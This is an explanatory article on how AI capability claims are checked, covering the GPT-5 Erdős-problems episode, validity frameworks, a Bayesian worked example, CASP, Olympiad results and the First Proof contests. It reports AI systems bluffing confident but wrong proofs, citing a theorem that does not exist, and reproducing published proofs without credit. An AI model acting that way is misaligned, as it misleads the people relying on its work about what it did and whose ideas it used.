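# How AI capability announcements are verified, and which methods have changed trust

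## What a capability announcement claims, and what makes a check convincing

A capability announcement is a public statement that a named AI system can do a certain task at a certain level. AI companies make these statements in technical papers, at product launches, and often in short social media posts. Most readers cannot see how the company obtained the result, because the model may be unreleased, the test questions may be private, and companies rarely publish a log of their failed attempts. Several practices aim to make these statements credible to outsiders, including blind competitions, secret test sets, outside evaluators, and results that a competent stranger can check, such as mathematical proofs. How convincing a practice is depends on exactly what the company claimed.

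### Ten Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted on X that the company's language model GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He also credited it with progress on eleven more and said that all of the problems had been open for decades. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed problems across more than a thousand papers. Nobody had gathered them in one place until the mathematician Thomas Bloom started an online list in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

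Bloom told Weil that the post was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised, as Nusca reported in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025).

GPT-5 had done a literature search. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's list one evening and thought that problem 339 looked too easy to be still open. ChatGPT gave him a reference to a published solution. *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Sawhney then teamed up with Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI. The two describe their method in a section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). For every problem marked "open", they gave the model a link or a screenshot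 and told it to search the internet for a solution despite that status. It found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more.

The trouble was that a problem listed as "open" on Bloom's site, Erdős Problems, may already have been solved. The site carries a disclaimer that a problem's open status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website". Sawhney and Sellke take it to mean, roughly, that at least one professional mathematician has looked for a published solution and failed to find one.

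eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) reconstructed how one turned into the other. On 12 October the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck posted, accurately, that GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years before. Sellke followed with ten problems "listed as open". Weil wrote "previously unsolved", and later admitted to having misunderstood Sellke's post, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*. The Decoder was less forgiving: Bubeck knew what the model had contributed and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" in a later post. Someone who finds a solution in a library has, after all, found a solution. But Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, counted 100,000 views of Bubeck's post and observed that people took it to mean original work. Nobody had faked a result or mismeasured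 anything. The finding was true when Sawhney and Sellke made it, and it became false in the retelling.

Some critics then understated what the model had done. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had "simply scraped answers off the internet". But the paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, and it treats a more general class of functions in different terminology. For problem 750, the published theorem concerned a slightly different question, and GPT-5 supplied the short missing step unprompted. Bloom thought the search ability was "useful and impressive enough" as it was, so an honest announcement would still have had a good result to report.

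Hobbyists made the same mistake within weeks. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, working with his friend Liam Price, announced that a language model had resolved problem 333 on its own. A few hours later, another user of the site pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and Quanta Magazine reports that nobody could find an earlier solution. The two announcements would have looked much alike to a reader who couldn't check the literature.

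### The parts of an announcement

Any capability announcement involves a system, a task, the conditions under which the system did the task, a score, and some general ability that the announcer or the reader infers from the score. Announcements often omit some of these. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that builds tests for AI systems, omits very little. It presents a new test made of 68 open problems that Bloom chose as both significant and hard. Comparing it with Weil's post shows how much a reader of the post had to guess.

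| Part | GPT-5 post, October 2025 | GPT-6 Astra result, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-5 | A pre-release GPT-6 Astra, run with published code |
| Task | Ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems | Prove or disprove 68 Erdős problems, all open as of August 2026 |
| Conditions | Not stated | One attempt per problem, $300 and 72 hours each, no internet access |
| Score | Ten solved, progress on eleven | 2 of 68, each with a proof that a computer checked |
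| General ability | Left to the reader, who thought of new mathematics | Breakthroughs on such problems are "real but still fairly uncommon" |

The system is usually a model inside a harness, also called scaffolding, which is code that gives the model tools, repeated calls or checks. Price did this by hand, asking a chatbot for a solution, giving the answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeating the process until an answer passed the check. A company may wrongly credit its new model for a result that the harness, a human collaborator or last year's model could have produced. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* made this complaint about an OpenAI announcement, arguing that showing a new model is a step up requires showing that earlier models fail at the task, since otherwise the result may come from a long search across many problems. Outsiders can make that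 comparison most easily when a model has open weights, meaning that its developer has released the model's parameters and anyone with the hardware can run it. They could not make it for the internal OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, though they could check the proof.

Companies usually define the task with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. But the task may turn out to be different from what its name suggests, as it did in the Erdős posts. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can also cause this, because the model may recall an answer that the test was supposed to make it work out. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan ran into something similar when they asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory. They were delighted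 by its elegant proof of half the answer until they learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. They concluded in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that the model had reproduced Alon's argument without giving the source.

A problem's apparent difficulty can also mislead. The mathematician Terence Tao warns that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", according to a summary of his remarks in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. A problem may have stayed open for fifty years because hardly anyone tried to solve it.

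The conditions of a result include elicitation and test-time compute, and both can change the result a lot. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. Test-time compute is the computation a system spends on answering, rather than on training. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little headway on a problem if they told it the answer was unknown, so they learned to prompt it as though the problem were easier than it was. According to Epoch AI's figures, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems under the fixed budget of $300 per problem. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, it solved those two again and three more. Each solution to the extra three cost between $363 and $1,384, so the fixed budget was a large part of why the score was 2 rather than 5. When an announcement omits its conditions, readers may compare results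 that are not comparable. The omission in October 2025 was worse, because the missing condition was the instruction to search the internet for an existing solution, and anyone who had known of it would have read Weil's sentence correctly.

An accurate score can still mislead if only selected results are reported. *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper that accompanies Epoch AI's benchmark, quotes Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." In August 2026, OpenAI presented ten new mathematical results and put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A success can also depend on chance. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts but problem 548 in only one of three, and someone who saw only a successful attempt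 at each would think the model equally reliable on both.

### From a score to an ability

Readers remember the last part of an announcement, the general ability, but no test measures it directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) borrows tools from psychometrics, the science of testing people, to assess claims of general ability. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), condenses the approach into three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match?

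A capability announcement makes a claim about either a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something one can measure directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a linear algebra textbook. A construct is an abstraction, such as "mathematical reasoning", that one can measure only indirectly. Suppose a system does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Concluding that it will also do well on the textbook exercises is a modest inference, and anybody with the textbook can test it. Concluding that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is a much larger inference, because expert reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and Olympiad scores provide little evidence of these.

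A longer step needs more evidence, which Salaudeen and colleagues sort under five kinds of validity. Content validity means the test covers the relevant material. Criterion validity means the score predicts another result that people already trust. Construct validity matters most for a claim about a construct. It requires that scores rise and fall with other measures of the same ability and don't track something unrelated, such as memorisation. External validity means the result holds in other settings, and consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on the scores.

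GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Companies have cited GPQA scores as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning". The same score can be used to support three claims: that the system can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in those sciences, that it can answer specialised scientific questions generally, and that it has a general reasoning ability that extends beyond human specialisms. GPQA is decent evidence for the narrowest claim, because experts wrote the questions and non-experts do markedly worse on them, although some topics may be missing. The broadest claim would need a lot of evidence from outside GPQA.

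Even the narrow inference can fail for a reason that Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, put into a formula. Ordinary test theory treats the observed result on question *i* as true ability on that question plus random error. For AI systems they propose something closer to

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed result, θᵢ the ability being measured and εᵢ the random error. The terms in between are shifts that come from the phrasing of the question (xᵢ), from settings (h) such as how random the model's sampling is, and from context (c) such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the question. Averaging over many questions shrinks the random error but does not remove a shift that pushes every answer the same way. A typical benchmark words each question only once, so its results don't separate the effect of wording from the ability.

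Applying the three questions to Weil's post makes its fault easy to find. The post claimed, or most readers took it to claim, that GPT-5 could prove things nobody had proved. Sawhney and Sellke had tested whether it could find papers, so their evidence strongly supported a claim about literature search but had little bearing on whether it could produce new proofs.

### Four conditions for a convincing check

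*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gives an early full statement of the idea that AI developers should make claims that others can test. The report grew out of a 2019 workshop and has dozens of contributors from companies, universities and civil society. It defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed using evidence and arguments. It also aims for "well-calibrated" trust, in which confidence in a claim is proportional to the evidence for it. The report deals mainly with claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy, but its reasoning applies to capability claims with little change. So does one of its caveats, that not all important claims can be verified.

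Passing a check is good evidence for an announced claim if four conditions hold: the check would fail if the claim were false, it is independent of the announcer, its result is reported whatever the outcome, and it tests the claim as worded. Each of these conditions is open to objection.

Almost no check would catch every false claim, so it is sensible to treat that requirement as a matter of degree and ask how often a false claim of a particular kind would pass. One of the strictest checks available is a formal proof, which is written so that a computer program can check every step. Epoch AI's benchmark requires one in the programming language Lean. Yet AI wrote the formal versions of 18 of the 68 problem statements, and Epoch AI acknowledges that they may still contain errors. A flawless proof of a wrongly translated statement would pass. Lean surely has bugs too, though Epoch AI expects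 false passes to be exceedingly rare. A larger gap is that a proof checker tests whether a proof is valid but can't test whether the result is new. A correct formal proof of problem 333 would have passed on Christmas morning, and Barreto's announcement would still have been wrong.

Independence matters because the announcer gains from a pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommended third-party auditing as an alternative to developers assessing themselves. But the people with the skill and access to test a leading model often have ties to the company that built it. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's original FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, OpenAI had also been the only buyer so far of access to the verifiers, the programs that check answers, for a separate, later benchmark that Epoch AI develops and owns by itself. Independence also doesn't guarantee accuracy.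 Sellke, who worked at OpenAI, described the October result correctly, while a newspaper columnist with no stake in it did not. Independence removes the tester's interest in a pass, but not the other reasons a check might pass regardless of the truth.

The reporting condition is unnecessary when the claim is only that a problem has been solved, because a valid proof is valid whether it came on the first attempt or the thousandth. Epoch AI published its extra solutions for this reason, saying a solution is of mathematical interest "however it was obtained", but kept them out of the score. A claim that a model solves problems of a certain kind also requires a record of its failures. In Epoch AI's case, most of the problems that GPT-6 Astra never solved had between two and five failed attempts each.

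The requirement that a check test the claim as worded seems the most obvious of the four, but Salaudeen and colleagues give the best argument against applying it rigidly. Hardly any test matches a broad claim exactly, so a strict reader would reject nearly all the evidence. They would keep an imperfect test and narrow the claim until the test supports it. Olympiad accuracy that fails to establish "reasoning", for example, may still establish something narrower and useful. This seems right, provided that the announcer narrows the claim in public. A check should also test the claim as an ordinary reader would understand it. "Found solutions" was defensible word by word, so a check of the literal sentence could have passed while almost every reader believed something false.

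### A worked example

Bayes' rule makes the argument more exact. Let C be the claim that a model has some ability, and suppose a reader starts at even odds on C. After seeing the evidence, the reader multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if C is true divided by the probability of seeing it if C is false. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

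In a self-report, the company says that its model has the ability. Companies nearly always announce a real success, so we can assume the probability of a self-report is 0.9 if C is true. They also announce some successes that are not real, through haste, selection or misunderstanding, so we can assume the probability is 0.45 if C is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.45 = 2, which changes even odds to 2 to 1 and raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 67%.

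Now suppose the reader has the result of a check instead of the self-report, and that a true claim passes the check with probability 0.9 and a false claim with probability 0.05. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, so the odds become 18 to 1 and confidence rises to about 95%. True claims produce favourable evidence equally often in both cases, so the check is more convincing only because false claims produce it less often. This is why the condition about failing matters so much.

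A model's own confidence can be weaker evidence than either. The mathematician Lauren Williams, who helped set a test of unpublished research problems for AI in early 2026, told Howlett that "90 percent of the time it will come up with a solution" and sound confident about it. If a confident proof appears nine times in ten whether or not the model has solved the problem, the ratio is 1 and the proof gives the reader no reason to move from 50%.

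The reader's initial belief also matters. If a claim is surprising and the reader gives it only a 5% chance beforehand, the self-report raises that to just under 10%, and the passed check to about 49%. This arithmetic underlies the old maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which Marcus put at the head of the post on the Erdős affair.

If the self-report and the check are independent given whether C is true, the reader can multiply their ratios to get 2 × 18 = 36, which takes the reader from 50% to about 97%. If the company only reruns its own flawed test, and the flaw is certain to produce the same result, the second run adds nothing and the reader stays at 67%. Selective reporting also weakens a check. Suppose the company can take the check 20 times, with an independent 5% chance each time that a false claim passes, and publishes only a pass. A false claim then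 has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least once, while a true claim is practically certain to. The ratio falls from 18 to about 1.6, and a reader who learns of the hidden attempts should drop from 95% to about 61%, below the 67% from the self-report alone. If the tester reports honestly, a check can also count against a claim. Under the original numbers, a single published failure takes the reader from 50% to about 10%.

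This arithmetic doesn't help if C is badly chosen. Sawhney and Sellke found GPT-5's references generally accurate and easy to verify by hand, so anyone who looked up the ten papers would have become nearly certain that the model could find lost solutions. But the same papers refuted the claim that the problems had been unsolved.

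## Blind competitions and blind grading

When a company enters a competition, someone else writes the task, sets the deadline and marks the answers. People often call such a competition "blind", a word that covers three protections. A competition can have any one of them without the others.

Contestants may be blind to the questions, meaning that nobody who built or ran the system saw them before the test. This guards against contamination and, if the answers are also unpublished, against a repeat of the Erdős mix-up. Graders may be blind to the source of an answer, which stops them from favouring a company they like or going easy on a famous name. People also sometimes call a contest blind when the organiser merely has no stake in who wins, and so has no reason to choose convenient questions or hide an awkward result.

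Fresh questions, blind grading and an impartial organiser do not show how a contestant produced its answer. Even with all three in place, a company's mathematicians could write a proof by hand and submit it under a model's name.

### The protein-folding contest

The usual model for a blind contest in science is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which the computational biologist John Moult and colleagues started in 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Laboratories can measure this shape, though it often takes months or years, and computer programs try to predict it from the amino acid sequence. Before CASP, researchers could test a program on proteins whose shapes were already published and adjust it, knowingly or not, until its predictions matched.

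CASP's organisers instead ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not released. Entrants receive only the sequences. Teams get about three weeks per protein, and fully automatic servers get three days. Outside assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures, and they see group numbers instead of names. They lay the predicted shape over the measured one and find the percentage of amino acids that land within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The main score is the average of these percentages:

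GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction with 60, 85, 95 and 100 per cent of its amino acids within those distances would score 85. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4, and Moult regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with experiment. The result was so far ahead of the field that the organisers wondered whether the team had cheated, the magazine Science reported at the time. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, therefore set the team a protein whose structure his own laboratory had failed to work out in ten years. Nobody knew the structure, so the team could not have copied it. With AlphaFold's prediction, Lupas's group made sense of its old X-ray data in half an hour.

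CASP, unlike most AI contests, takes its right answers from measurements, which leaves assessors little room for personal preference. It also separates automatic servers from teams that use human judgement. DeepMind entered as a team and later described stepping in by hand on a few targets, so strictly speaking, the contest supported a claim about a group of people using a program. Outsiders could test the program by itself only after DeepMind released the code in 2021.

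### Olympiad medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems, each worth seven points, over two days. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42, having solved five problems and failed the sixth. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes this result as gold-medal level. The minimum score for a gold medal that year was 35.

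The IMO coordinators who mark the students' papers graded Google DeepMind's proofs to the same standard. OpenAI chose its own graders, three former IMO medallists who marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's effort, objected that nobody could claim a medal without the IMO's marking guidelines, which are not public, since losing a single point would have meant silver. His objection to the word "gold" is fair, but it matters less for the mathematics, because OpenAI published its proofs and anyone with the training could mark them.

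Official grading did not cover how either company had obtained its proofs. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the organisers could not validate the methods, including how much computation the companies had used, whether any human had taken part, and whether the results could be reproduced. The IMO could say that a correct proof is valid, whoever or whatever wrote it. Google DeepMind included much the same caveat in its announcement and disclosed that it had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on tackling Olympiad questions. OpenAI said its model had worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. Readers had to take both companies' word for these conditions, so on this point the official result was no stronger than the unofficial one.

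Terence Tao explained that week why the conditions matter so much. In his example, a team that would have missed bronze under the normal rules might reach gold if students had several days for each problem, a team leader rephrased the questions for them, and the team compared drafts and submitted only the best. If the team still did badly, it could withdraw and say nothing. AI had already entered under altered rules in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that human experts first translated the problems into the systems' formal languages.

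The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the leading contest for university programming teams. At its World Finals in September 2025, OpenAI's entry solved all twelve problems, the best student team solved eleven and Google's entry solved ten. Each company ran its own system by arrangement with the organisers. The contest's judging software marked the programs by running them on secret test cases, so hiding the contestants' names from it would have added nothing. However, readers could learn little from the score alone about which system had earned it. According to OpenAI, GPT-5, which was available to the public, solved eleven problems, and an unreleased experimental model solved the last on the ninth submission. Contest rules also let student teams resubmit, with a time penalty.

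A year after the double gold, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also called RedNote), said that their systems had earned full marks at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 students earned full marks. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit answers by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the IMO's organisers graded its answers and that the rules strictly forbade human intervention during the test. A promotional item from 中华网, *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), quotes a statement from the IMO in which Dolinar confirms that Huawei earned "a perfect score of 42 points".

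Both companies ran their own systems, so the gap from 2025 remained. Handing over the problems after the exam also slightly weakens the protection of unseen questions, because people discuss Olympiad problems online within hours and a system with internet access could find those discussions. Huawei's result is easy to over-read because its entry carried the name of its consumer assistant, Celia. 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, notes that the entry was an agent built for contests that could call algebra and geometry tools, not a general model. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to four leading models and reported on LinkedIn that all four had scored a perfect 42. By then, even with careful grading, the exam could no longer be used to distinguish strong systems.

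### First Proof, February 2026

Eleven mathematicians started the First Proof project because they considered contest questions a poor guide to research. In early February 2026, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented ten questions that had come up in the mathematicians' own work. For each question, one of the authors already had a proof of roughly five pages or less, and the group believed that no answer had ever appeared online or in a talk. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, controlled tests can fix four of the five faults it lists in the evidence from announced mathematical results. The exception is contamination, which questions with unpublished answers are meant to prevent.

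The authors posted their answers in encrypted form and promised to release them on 13 February. Nobody could read the answers during the week before that, and afterwards anyone could confirm that the authors had not altered them in response to the submissions. A later section covers cryptographic commitments, which develop the same idea. The organisers had no funding for the project, and none of them worked for or advised an AI company while taking part.

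The batch's other rules were deliberately loose. Anyone could enter, using any system and any prompts. The authors asked for full transcripts but could not require them. They set no marking scheme and said the list should not be treated as a benchmark.

Even the people who wrote the questions found it hard to keep them unseen. They had tested about twenty candidate questions on commercial models beforehand. They switched off data sharing, but Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for thirty. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, a proof nearly identical to the answer to the ninth problem also already existed. An archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, who wrote the first problem, contained a sketch of its answer, but the models still could not fill in the gaps.

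In the organisers' own trials, AI produced a confident proof for each of the ten problems, but only two were correct. OpenAI then posted the results of a week-long sprint in which its newest internal models worked with "expert feedback" from mathematicians. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought six of the ten solutions were likely to be correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked how anybody could judge "how much is human and how much is AI". Google's mathematical system Aletheia also attempted the batch (*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, 2026). Looking back in June, Scientific American described the companies' internal efforts as opaque and as "vastly outperforming their public models", so the most impressive results of the first batch were the hardest for outsiders to check.

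### The second batch: who ran the systems

For the next round the organisers decided to run every test themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, set five conditions for entry:

- The system had to be code that calls publicly available models, meaning models that any member of the public could use by 28 May 2026.
- It had to take in ten problems, solve them in one go without further interaction, and finish within 24 hours.
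- It had to log its tokens, the small chunks of text by which companies bill for model use, though it could use as many as it liked.
- The organisers had to be free to publish its code, logs and output.
- It had to perform about as well as the best public models did in a single attempt.

Four systems entered. OpenAI supplied ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a plain prompt and no harness. Its team included Sébastien Bubeck and Mehtaab Sawhney, who both figured in the Erdős affair. The other three were harnesses from academic teams: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Momus from Princeton. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes the team's practice runs on 33 problems, 30 of them from researchers who had answered a call for open questions.

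First Proof started a fresh rented computer for each harness, copied over its code and the ten problems, and shut the machine down after collecting the output. Only the operator could connect to it from outside. Abouzaid and colleagues describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed", up from "not verified" in February. "Near" seems right because the models ran on the companies' servers, so each question reached a company's computers as the test began, and the organisers could not see what happened there. However, secretly getting a human expert to solve ten problems from ten fields within a day would be difficult, and being caught would harm a company far more than losing the contest. A test in a secure enclave, discussed in a later section, closes this gap by hiding the questions from the developer as well.

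The organisers also took more care over the problems. Contributors agreed not to show them to any AI system except through a service that retained no data, and not to work for AI companies between March and September. Before the test they tried the problems on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and high-effort versions of ChatGPT 5.5, and none solved any of the ten that went into the benchmark. They could not try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because OpenAI did not offer it without data retention.

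Because this screening left only problems that the screening models had failed to solve, a system that solves half of a batch might do much better on a working mathematician's ordinary lemmas. The screening may also have put Momus at a disadvantage, because Momus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that had already failed on these problems. Momus also had technical faults during the test, so its low score is weak evidence about either the harness or the model.

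### Thirty referees and thirty-nine proofs

The systems produced 39 of the expected 40 solutions, because repeated errors on OpenAI's side stopped ProofCouncil from answering problem 6. The organisers gave each solution a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and sent it to two or three of the thirty expert referees. Most of the refereeing took place at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit for rejection. They counted an error as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without showing them the solution again.

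The referees knew that every solution came from an AI system, because First Proof included no human ones. The animal names could prevent favouritism between systems, but not a general bias for or against machine-written proofs. The editors knew which system each animal name stood for, and they turned the referees' recommendations into verdicts. However, First Proof published the referee reports along with the verdicts, so readers can check whether the verdicts follow from the reports.

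Across all systems, seven problems received at least one passing grade, meaning minor revisions or better. ProofCouncil solved six, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness five each, and Momus one. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, put the UCLA harness ahead of ChatGPT, but both passed on the same number of problems in the published verdicts.

A passing grade meant that the mathematics was correct or could easily be corrected. The organisers told referees to rate any correct and comprehensible solution at minor revisions or better, however poor its writing or citations. Problem 2 shows how lenient this rule was. Its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had written in advance that a system would have to either invent its own proof or adapt one of his earlier papers to a new setting. Three systems adapted the paper. ProofCouncil's solution followed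 it line by line in places, and even used the same labels, without citing it. A human author who did this would probably have been rejected immediately. Keeping answers unpublished is therefore only a partial defence against contamination, because the idea behind an answer may already be in print.

ProofCouncil's pass on problem 5, which concerns equations with random noise, is harder to dismiss than some others. The three mathematicians who contributed the problem had needed four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil found a different argument for $313 and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than theirs. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. On problem 4, ProofCouncil spent $951 and made only partial progress, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the result from a theorem that does not exist. The mistake in one rejected solution to problem 5 was about whether a property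 holds everywhere or almost everywhere. Referees with less expertise might have missed errors like these.

Ten problems are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If they are treated as a random sample from a larger pool, a score of six gives a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83% for the true success rate.

### The missing models, and the money

The rules allowed only public models. This excluded Aletheia and the full version of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had not released. Kevin Barreto, whose own Erdős announcements had had mixed results, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked the companies' internal models to be tested, "just to see where the actual frontier currently is". The organisers chose public models because they wanted to inform mathematicians about tools available to them, and to know all the prompts and any human help involved.

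Both positions are reasonable, but Barreto's objection matters more for verifying announcements. Companies tend to make their most surprising claims about models that nobody else can run. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, announced three weeks before First Proof published these results, was one such claim. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's score of five neither supported nor undermined it. First Proof could have included unreleased models only by letting companies run them, which would have brought back the problem from February.

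*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) calls First Proof "an independent assessment", but its funding slightly weakens that claim. The first batch took no money. For the second, the organisers solicited unrestricted donations from companies whose systems they were considering for the test. Anthropic and OpenAI donated, and a grant from Google.org was pending. The donations went towards creating the problems and assessing the solutions, including modest research funding for each referee, and none went to the editors or the foundation's directors. Foundations unconnected with any contestant also paid part of the costs. Contestants were therefore helping to fund the referees, but the referees did not know which solutions came from which contestant. The donations are more likely to influence decisions that anonymity does not cover, such as who may enter and how the organisers describe the results.

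### The third batch, October 2026

The June scores were soon beaten. Between 2 and 5 October the organisers ran five systems on ten new problems, this time with human proofs of up to twelve pages, and thirty reviewers graded the anonymised answers at Carnegie Mellon University. In the press release accompanying the results, First Proof (2026) reported nine correct solutions for ProofCouncil and seven for GPT-6 Astra. Every problem was solved by at least one system.

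| System | Main base model | Solved in June, and cost | Solved in October, and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra | 6 for $3,186 | 9 for $1,888 |
| OpenAI, no harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra | 5 for $117 | 7 for $36 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 for $4,799 | Not tested |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 for $1,014 | Not tested |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not tested | 4 |
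| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3, with five problems declined |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open weights) | Not tested | 0 for about $2,000 |

According to the press release, ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each gained two problems. Under the June verdicts, ProofCouncil gained three, or two if it is credited with problem 6, which the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved but for the technical failure. The improvement is probably real, since it came with lower costs and longer permitted proofs. But nobody has shown that the two sets of problems were equally hard, and the 95% interval for a score of nine, calculated the same way as for June, runs from about 60% to 98% and overlaps the June interval.

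Comparisons within the October batch are safer because all the systems faced the same problems. Three of them relied on GPT-6 Astra and scored nine, seven and four, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). The lowest score was for MerLean, a harness that did worse than the bare model. These scores support the argument by Jiang and colleagues, several of whom built the UCLA harness, that evaluators should assess the whole recorded workflow, including the model, tools, spending and human help.

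The organisers also changed the marking to discourage bluffing. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that correctness now ran from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. Suppose, for simplicity, that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A system that is right with probability *p* can then expect *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points from answering, which is more than the zero for declining only if *p* is above one half. Siege declined five problems and got three of its five submissions right, so a count of solved problems leaves out some good judgement about when to decline. The count is also weak evidence of the best Anthropic could do, since the company chose which model to enter. ProofCouncil used a different Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, among its helpers.

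Reviewers now scored exposition and attribution separately from correctness, so the scores could distinguish a correct proof that borrowed without credit from one that cited its sources properly. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. Humanize was the first entrant with an open-weight model, and all its submissions contained major errors. Reviewers thought Humanize was generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025.

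Because everything is published, each batch can serve as a blind test only once. The developers of a harness called Ansatz later ran it on the October problems, withholding the contributors' notes from it and using a second language model to compare its results with the published answers. They acknowledge that the second model only compared statements and did not review proofs. But even a full expert review could not have made the test blind, because the problems and answers were already public. First Proof plans its next batch for January 2027, with a separate test for open-weight systems, and will need new problems for it. In February its founders estimated that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable problems a year.

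## Held-out and private test sets

Unlike First Proof, most benchmarks give the same questions to every new model, often for years. Their designers rely on a held-out test set, which is a set of questions kept out of training and used only for measurement. If the designers also keep the questions unpublished, it is a private test set. Both kinds are meant to produce a score that predicts how a model would do on similar questions it hasn't seen.

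### What a held-out score estimates

Imagine a large pool of similar questions, from which someone draws 500 at random after a model is finished. The model's score on the 500 will differ from its score on the whole pool only through the luck of the draw, and a standard result in statistics limits that luck. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a study of leaderboards for machine-learning contests, give the limit for *k* models at once:

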